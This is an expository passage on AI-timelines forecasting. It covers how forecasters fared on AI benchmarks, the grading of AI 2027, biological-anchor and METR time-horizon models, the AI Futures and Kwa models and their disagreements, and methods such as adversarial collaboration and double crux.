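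By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
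|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad: gold-medal standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four tests, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. That would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

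But the four results weren't independent, because they all depended on how quickly large language models improved, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended. If we treat the results as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only 2:1 to 4:1. The tournament is good evidence that forecasters underestimated one wave of progress, but weaker evidence that they generally underestimate AI.

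The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. Their predictions were closer to the actual outcomes in AI but further from them in green technology, so their advantage on AI could come partly from general optimism about their own subjects rather than a better understanding of them. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

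Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change or continuing the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, however.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the most accurate forecasters shared a view of long-term dangers, such as the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. This result concerns risk, not dates, and 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Still, the accurate short-term forecasters did not cluster around one long-term view, so their accuracy gives no reason to adopt any particular one.

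A question that resolves in 2030 is more directly about AI timelines. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### Newer forecasts of tests and revenue

People who expected fast progress predicted AI test results more accurately. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI progress in the coming year, and 421 people did. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI lists their median forecasts alongside the actual results.

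| Measure | Level given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults fixed) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
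| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(The revenue figures are annualised, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open, which raised the starting levels for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to about 72% and 24%.)

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date figure for the end of 2024. Applying their predicted growth to the better figure of about $6.4 billion raises the forecast to nearly $22 billion, which is still far too low.

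Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same kind of mistake. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on every test except FrontierMath, but predicted revenue of only $17 billion. She notes that people are usually thought to do the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

The LEAP panel was more cautious about AI test scores. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

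Progress that experts had expected to take five years had apparently happened almost at once. But the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 reached that level by solving five. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two. The experts' forecasts were too low, but each solved problem raises the score by nearly seven points, which exaggerates their error.

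In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best AI at the time had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert predicted that the best result by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, while the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 and the median member of the public predicted 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with more than seven months of the year remaining, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

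The public's forecast was already too low, and the other two would probably be too low as well if the next models were substantially better. One new model accounted for most of the growth the panel had expected in the whole year. However, METR's figures are estimates, so a 15-minute gap between a forecast and a result means very little.

### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains many numerical predictions, which its authors later scored. The scenario's dates were close to co-author Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Comparing the scenario with events therefore tests a forecast that he actually held.

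The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast each quantity had grown relative to the AI 2027 scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted one.

The individual results differ a great deal. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. They had also expected other companies to trail the leader by three to nine months, but the leading American companies were at most about two months apart.

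The overall grade depends on how the results are weighted. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace rises from 65% to 75% and the median to 84%. The graders sensibly preferred to weight each subject equally, although this lowered their grade, because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it there will be.

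The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version we use. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the forecasters' model that reaches advanced AI on the scenario's schedule, but only two-thirds as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error.

They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but these are harder to score. For example, they wrote in the scenario that companies would update their models frequently. One reader complained that he had taken this to mean every day or week, while the authors counted 2025's more frequent releases as a success. Independent graders might have been stricter.

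If AI progressed at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated programming to AI far more capable than people would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their predictions for 2025 had been too optimistic, but the correction delayed their scenario by only a year or two.

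### Dates that move both ways

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. In April 2026, the team moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August its dates moved slightly earlier again.

A larger change followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that these estimates put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most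 bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029.

When the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, AI's contribution to research was one of the quantities that had grown more slowly than predicted. It is also among the hardest to measure, as METR's trials with programmers showed. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. The new date depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company, so it doesn't yet show that *AI 2027* was right about the timing.

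On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system has also moved in both directions. It fell by roughly two decades between 2021 and 2023, to the early 2030s, then rose by a year or two during 2025.

A good forecast should change when new evidence arrives, so frequent revisions alone don't show that forecasters are incompetent. But the direction of the changes shouldn't be predictable. Someone who expects to name a later date next year already has a reason to name a later date now. In the 1960s, Good postponed his dates by more years than had passed between his forecasts, while the HLMI dates in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier each time after 2016. Repeated moves in one direction suggest that people were too slow to use what they knew, although a few moves could share a direction by chance.

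### Impressive early, useful late

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Much of the record fits this. AI passed the 2022 tournament's tests earlier than forecasters expected, while driverless cars came late. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also fits. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of his later co-authors, reports that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, but that the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't arrive.

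Revenue is the main exception. Even people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted only about half of what the three companies earned. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports Patel, but acknowledges that, judging by revenue, AI became useful faster than either side had predicted.

"Deployment" can mean very different things. A company can sell a chatbot to millions of people as soon as it works fairly well, because a person can check the answers. A driverless car has to work almost perfectly, and a hydrogen plant has to be built. Patel's view could be defended by arguing that revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain, but that is a weaker explanation. METR's programmers believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and a company could pay for such a tool for a while. But it is hard to believe that customers increased their spending almost fivefold in a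 year mostly by mistake.

Test scores don't always rise faster than forecast. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than either the AI Digest forecasters or *AI 2027* predicted. Errors also depend on the forecaster as well as on what is being forecast. The tournament's participants and the LEAP panel underestimated test scores, while the forecasts of people with short timelines were about right or slightly too high.

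The planning fallacy makes people expect results too soon, so it can't explain why forecasters underestimated test scores. It best explains Musk's driverless car forecasts, because he was predicting his own company's work, although he also had incentives to predict early dates. The hydrogen forecasters weren't building the plants, but they may have relied on the plans of companies that were, and so adopted those companies' optimism.

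A forecaster correcting for the planning fallacy therefore has good reason to expect a company's product later than the company predicts, especially if the product must work safely in the physical world. Pushing back forecasts of test scores in the same way would have increased the errors of the tournament and the LEAP panel.

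## Models that turn the same data into different dates

A forecaster can build a model by listing what drives AI progress, putting a number on each driver and calculating a date. This is less crude than moving every forecast a few years later or earlier. Two people who use the same model can compare their numbers to see which ones explain the gap between their dates. They often agree about the measurements and differ over numbers that nobody has measured.

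### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built what became the best-known timelines model of its day. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution, and when someone could afford that much.

Nobody knew how much training such an AI would need, so Cotra compared it with natural processes that had produced intelligence. She started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. By the age of 32, a person has lived a billion seconds, and their brain has done about 10²⁴ calculations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution did perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted six such comparisons, which she called anchors, by how plausible she found them.

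| Anchor | What training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does while a person grows up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network learning from tasks of hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network learning from tasks of weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network that holds about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
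| Evolution | As much computation as evolution did | 10% |

She assigned the other 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would get more efficient, and how much more companies would spend. Forecasters combine these trends into effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gains in efficiency. Her median was about 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

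The choice of weights can move the forecast by years. In the three horizon anchors, tasks that last a thousand times as long need a thousand times as much computation. If effective compute grows tenfold every three years, that difference adds nine years. Two people who agree about brains, chips and budgets will therefore give dates nine years apart if one thinks AI can learn from tasks of a few minutes and the other thinks it needs tasks of a few days.

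In 2022 Cotra herself moved her median earlier, to about 2040, partly because training on short tasks had come to seem more likely to work. She was also using a lower bar, an AI that could automate AI research and so bring about the remaining advances.

Yudkowsky objected to this comparison in 2021, arguing that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when a computer could draw that much power. He pointed out that people who forecast AGI tend to place it about 30 years ahead, as Cotra had.

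Earlier forecasts based on the brain have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Ray Kurzweil both settled on the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has done surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't arrived yet, so their forecasts look like successes only to someone who already expects AGI at about that time.

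Later models kept Cotra's method and added the effect of AI on AI research. Tom Davidson's version originally gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Extrapolating time horizons

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from what AI systems did instead of guessing from comparisons with the human brain. They usually extrapolate METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In spring 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That is at the edge of what METR's task suite can measure, and METR considers anything higher unreliable.

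The calculation needs only two more numbers, the doubling time and the horizon at which AI could replace programmers:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ present horizon)

If an AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, that is 125 times the present figure, or about seven doublings. A requirement of 6,000 hours, or three working years, adds another one and a half doublings. METR has published three doubling times, which differ only in how far back the trend begins.

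| Horizon needed | 89 days (since 2024) | 131 days (since 2023) | 196 days (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 6,000 hours | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 |

The dates in this table differ by up to three years, although they all come from the same measurements. A stricter standard of success would make them even later. At 80% success, the same Mythos preview had a horizon of only about three hours, which is more than two doublings below its horizon at the less strict standard and would add 7 to 15 months.

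Even so, no reasonable choice of these numbers gives a date near 2050. On the slowest trend, a forecaster who expects an automated coder in 2050 would have to assume that it needs a horizon of more than a hundred billion working years, which is about 44 doublings away. People who expect late dates must therefore think that the trend will slow down, or that success on METR's tasks doesn't show that an AI can do a programmer's job.

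### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks an exponential trend is too slow. Its members expect AI to one day beat people at tasks of every length, which would make AI's time horizon infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so they conclude that the growth must at some point be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

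Lifland gave another reason on AXRP. An AI that can do a one-minute task may need many new skills to do a five-minute one, but an AI that can carry out a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills for a five-hundred-year project, because it has already learned to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that METR's task lengths come from people who succeeded. If one person in 10,000 can do a task, and does it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task however hard it is for everyone else. A horizon can therefore stay finite even when AI does better than most people. Lifland agreed, and said that the curve of success rate against task length doesn't seem to have started flattening as expected.

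The table shows how much the rate of shortening matters. It starts from 16 hours in spring 2026, and the first doubling takes 131 days.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Early 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 95% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2033 |
| 99% | Autumn 2028 | 2062 |
| 100% (exponential) | Autumn 2028 | Never |

The dates for a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year, barely change, so the question matters only to someone who thinks an AI needs a far longer horizon. The measurements don't settle it, because a few years of data can't reliably distinguish 95% from 99%.

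METR's trend sped up after 2024, which could be the start of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo doubted that explanation in December 2025 because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. He thought the more likely cause was that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of training at the same pace.

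### The first AI Futures model and its critics

One such model, from the research behind *AI 2027*, extrapolated the time horizon to the level of a superhuman coder. This is an AI as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to something slower. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 90% as long as the last. He told AXRP that the 90% figure had simply seemed "roughly reasonable", and the model included no uncertainty about it.

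In 2025 titotal, the blogger who helped expose the error about the LEAP panel, published a long critique in which one of the main targets was the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. With a first doubling of four and a half months, that takes less than four years, regardless of whether AI can now do tasks that take a second or a week. The choice of curve therefore guaranteed an early date, and titotal thought the forecast gave little evidence for it.

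Lifland agreed to make several changes but still argued that superexponential growth was plausible. He also defended publishing a flawed model, because others could see the reasoning behind *AI 2027* and improve on it. The critique gives this second argument some support, since nobody could have found the same problem in a date based on intuition alone.

### The December 2025 model

The replacement model also starts from METR's trend, then adjusts it. Growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow, which delays the automated coder. AI's help with research and progressively shorter doubling times bring its arrival forward. The model measures progress in effective compute instead of years, so a slowdown in chip production automatically slows growth in the time horizon.

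After coding, the model covers research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from their results. An AI with the taste of the best human researcher can automate the rest of AI research. The last stage follows such AIs as they improve themselves, until they approach the limits of intelligence. Running the model many times with different values for each uncertain number gives a distribution of dates.

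With Lifland's median values and superexponential growth, the old model gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder. The new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
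| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The two-year delay came partly from correcting a mistake in the old model, which left out the fact that each software improvement makes the next one harder to find. The old model assumed that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that would speed up today's research a million times. Even that AI would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to the best possible.

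The authors say that corrections like this one changed their views more than the new evidence of 2025 did. They used much the same data as before, but fixing their arithmetic moved their date by years.

They kept the assumption that titotal had criticized. Lifland now puts 90% on superexponential growth, with a wide range of possible rates. He set the rate mainly by judging how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without checking what date his answers would imply. He also gave a little weight to past data.

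Kwa, the METR researcher, found that changing this one number can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year shift is almost as large as the gap between Kokotajlo's date and the median expert's date for AGI, though the milestones differ. The effect is smaller with some other settings. In December, Kokotajlo's own settings gave 2029, and switching to a pure exponential delayed this only to 2034.

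### Kokotajlo against Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland built this model together, look at the same data and talk constantly, so comparing their forecasts is a good way to find where disagreement arises. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030.

One input is the doubling time of AI's time horizon. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimates it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. The best AI at the time had a horizon of about 1.5 hours at 80% success, so it needed about ten more doublings to reach one working year. The half-month difference per doubling adds up to only about five months.

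Forecasters also differ in the time horizon they require. Kokotajlo had required three working years at 80% success, but cut this to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months. On a simple exponential, someone who kept the three-year requirement and used Lifland's doubling time would forecast a date about a year later than Kokotajlo's, which is still only half of the gap.

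Much of the remaining difference probably came from how each man treated the model's result. In December, Lifland's inputs gave late 2030. He then moved his median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo's inputs gave late 2029, and he left his median there. He too felt he should err on the side of later dates, but he had private information that suggested earlier ones, and a strong feeling that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years off.

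In December their medians were about two and a half years apart. Differences in their inputs explain one year of that gap, and Lifland's manual correction explains the other year and a half. By April both medians had moved more than a year earlier, so most of the gap remained. In August Lifland still gave the same two reasons for a later date.

His correction resembles the outside view because he based it partly on his own record. One version of the first model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He moved this to 2030, which he now thinks looked more accurate. But one earlier model is a very small reference class. The two men disagree less about AI than their dates suggest, since much of the gap comes from how far each trusts a model they built themselves.

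Both men's forecasts are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Another forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, first placed his own views between theirs. After thinking more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### Measuring the speed-up instead

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the project extrapolates the uplift minus 1.

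Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028. The table varies the present uplift and keeps his other two numbers.

| Present uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
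|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | Higher figure from METR's second experiment | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | Lower figure from the same experiment | Spring 2030 |

The second experiment probably understated the speed-up, while staff surveys, like the impressions of the programmers in METR's first trial, probably overstate it. The true speed-up is likely between the two, but that range is wide.

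The doubling time is even less certain. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model from September 2025, and 4 with the Mythos preview seven months later. Taken literally, those figures imply a doubling time of two months. The authors argue that consistent exaggeration wouldn't change the rate of growth. However, the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a different kind of average, so some of the rise may come from how the figures were calculated. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who sensed slower growth.

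The authors also extrapolated AI companies' revenue to the level they would expect with an automated coder. The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the same people chose the values for all three methods and all three use the same projections of computing power. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift values.

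The authors' later move to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher also relied on an estimated speed-up, METR's figure for Anthropic.

### A model with fewer parts

Kwa distrusted the AI Futures model's dependence on time horizons and wrote a smaller model in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes this smaller model, which has 8 adjustable numbers compared with 33 in the AI Futures model.

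His central quantity is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and he assumes that they are always the bottleneck:

speed-up of research labour = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and the work goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% of them, the work goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Research as a whole speeds up less, because experiments also need computing power and each improvement makes the next one harder.

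Kwa chose cautious assumptions for his model, in which AI never automates the last of the work and time horizons play no part. Even so, his median date for 99% automation is 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

This is some evidence that the early dates don't depend on superexponential growth. But Kwa took his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking around, so he shares many of the AI Futures Project's beliefs. He also assumes that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. Someone who thinks the share was 5% would need a different starting point, and no backtest can determine which starting point is right, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

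### Whether scaling is enough

All these models assume that more computing power and better algorithms will keep producing more capable AI. Whether they will is a crux, meaning that forecasters disagree about the answer and that learning it would change their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues place it alongside disputes about how fast capabilities will grow and how fast society will change.

The best evidence that scaling is enough is that predicted limits have repeatedly failed to appear. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April, progress in coding had been faster than he expected, and the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept up with METR's fast trend. Kwa says that companies have found several ways to use more computing power, from larger training runs to longer reasoning before an answer, and that finding one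 or two more could sustain progress.

Sceptics can point to abilities that people have and current AI may lack. Kokotajlo takes two of these seriously: learning continually from experience and learning from few examples. He suspects AI could automate its own research without them, for example by learning from thousands of copies at work at the same time, but nobody has shown that this works. A forecaster who thinks a new idea is necessary has little to extrapolate from.

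Money and chips are a more measurable limit. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. After that, clusters costing around a trillion dollars would strain even the American economy. In Kwa's model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. A tenfold increase takes about two and a half years at the first rate and ten at the last.

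This is why some forecasts have both an early median and a long tail of later dates. If present methods need only one or two more tenfold increases, AGI will probably arrive around 2030. If they need six, it could take decades, even though every trend looks strong today.

### From benchmarks to messy work

METR's tasks are mostly programming jobs with a clear goal and a way to check the result, while much other work has neither. An AI can write an excellent email, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, but it can't follow up on a conversation that nobody told it about.

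The best evidence that the gains carry over comes from programmers who use AI every day. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and changed his mind two months later. By February 2026 Anthropic's coding tool, then nine months old, was earning at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year.

Programming may be the easiest case, though. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence in July 2026 and found the signs of acceleration less decisive than they first look, because AI still struggles with complicated real-world work. Researchers have tried to measure this with simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. Wiblin considers the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions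 about AGI.

The nature of the gap between AI's performance on METR's tasks and on messy work matters more than its size. If AI's horizon on messy work were only a thirtieth of its horizon on METR's tasks but doubled at the same rate, catching up would take about five more doublings. At METR's rates, that adds 14 to 32 months, which is too little to move a forecast from 2028 to 2050. The date moves by decades only if AI improves much more slowly at messy work, or if that work depends on skills that the present trend doesn't include.

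Few people have measured a trend in messy work for long enough to tell these cases apart. One skeptic, commenting on the April update, suggested testing whether people can build a working machine with hundreds of moving parts from an AI's design. That would give forecasters something to track besides programming.

### Whether faster research compounds

Someone who thinks AI lacks several abilities could still expect AGI soon if they also think AI systems will do the research needed to add those abilities quickly. This requires a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI.

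Lifland reduces the strength of the loop to two numbers, M and β. In this model, when software becomes ten times as efficient, AI's better taste multiplies research effort by 10 to the power M. The next tenfold gain in efficiency requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 10 to the power β. If M is greater than β, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, even with no new chips. If β is greater, the loop fades.

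In the first AI Futures model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. With the median values of December 2025, and research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, a sixteenfold speed-up takes two and a half years in the first case and more than five in the second. The slowdown is far from certain, since doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

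A new result favours the faster side. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, reports that in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The tests used tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show how well it would choose the direction of a whole research programme.

The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. The strongest reason for doubt is that researchers need computing power as well as ideas. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the largest past advances in algorithms needed big increases in hardware. Lifland partly agrees. He recalled that in his own model, unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times faster, because the experiments still have to run.

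This dispute affects the date of an automated coder much less than it affects how long it then takes to reach an AI that beats experts at everything. Kwa's model rules out a runaway loop and still gives 2032 for near-complete automation.

### How fast use spreads

A company that builds an automated coder can use it the same day, so the speed at which other businesses adopt AI hardly affects that milestone. The speed of adoption matters a great deal for forecasts of economic change. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil and another Epoch researcher compare dates for milestones such as sustained economic growth above 5% a year, and their estimates differ by factors of two or three. They argue about whether the change will come from superhuman researchers or from the automation of ordinary jobs throughout the economy.

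Revenue is the best evidence for fast adoption. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach that level in about 2038.

Nobody should take either date literally, since every earlier industry that grew this fast levelled off. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but in August the authors assumed that the leading company's revenue would grow only five- to sevenfold a year, and they expected that growth to slow. They also admit that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

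Slow adoption could still delay the technology itself, because sales help pay for the next generation of chips. If customers find that AI can't handle the messy parts of their work, companies will have less to spend on training, and computing power will grow more slowly than any of these models assume.

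## Structured debates between people who disagree

Most arguments about AI timelines take place in essays and interviews, where nobody has to say in advance what would change their mind. Some researchers have organised debates that require people to do this. The participants in one two-month debate in 2023 disagreed about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and their estimates of when AI will displace humans as the main force in the world also differed by about 400 years.

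### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views design and run a study together. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, they first pinpoint their disagreement and agree on what evidence would settle it. They then gather the evidence and publish the results jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Agreeing on the test beforehand makes it harder for the losing side to find fault with it.

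Kahneman did much to promote the method. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recounts his 2003 complaint that unstructured scientific disputes become bitter and unproductive. One of his own collaborations, from 2001, tested whether people still commit the conjunction fallacy when asked about frequencies instead of probabilities.

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations how the work had gone. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held under some conditions. No one said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again.

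All of these scholars had finished or nearly finished their projects, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that the few collaborations that exist are often indecisive and don't overcome people's biases. One arbiter in Isch and colleagues' survey explained the lack of conversions by saying that the results tended to show both sides had exaggerated, which gave nobody a reason to switch sides completely.

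Opponents in an adversarial collaboration usually design an experiment together to test their disagreement, but no experiment can show when AGI will arrive. If they disagree about AI timelines, they have to find another question that will be answered sooner and whose answer would affect both of their forecasts.

### Double crux

Double crux, which Duncan Sabien described in 2017, is a procedure for finding a crux that two people share. Two people could use it if, for example, Ana thinks an automated coder will arrive by 2030 and Ben thinks it won't.

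1. They state the disagreement precisely, including what would count as an automated coder.
2. Each lists the beliefs behind their own view and asks of each one, "If I learned that this was false, would I change my mind?"
3. They compare their lists and look for a claim that both views depend on and that only one of them accepts.
4. They work out what evidence would settle the claim, and go and look for it. If they can't settle it, they treat the claim as their new disagreement and start again.

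Ana may realise that her date depends on AI being able to do months of unfamiliar work without help, and Ben may realise that he would give an earlier date if he thought AI could do that. They can then debate or test this ability instead of arguing about 2030.

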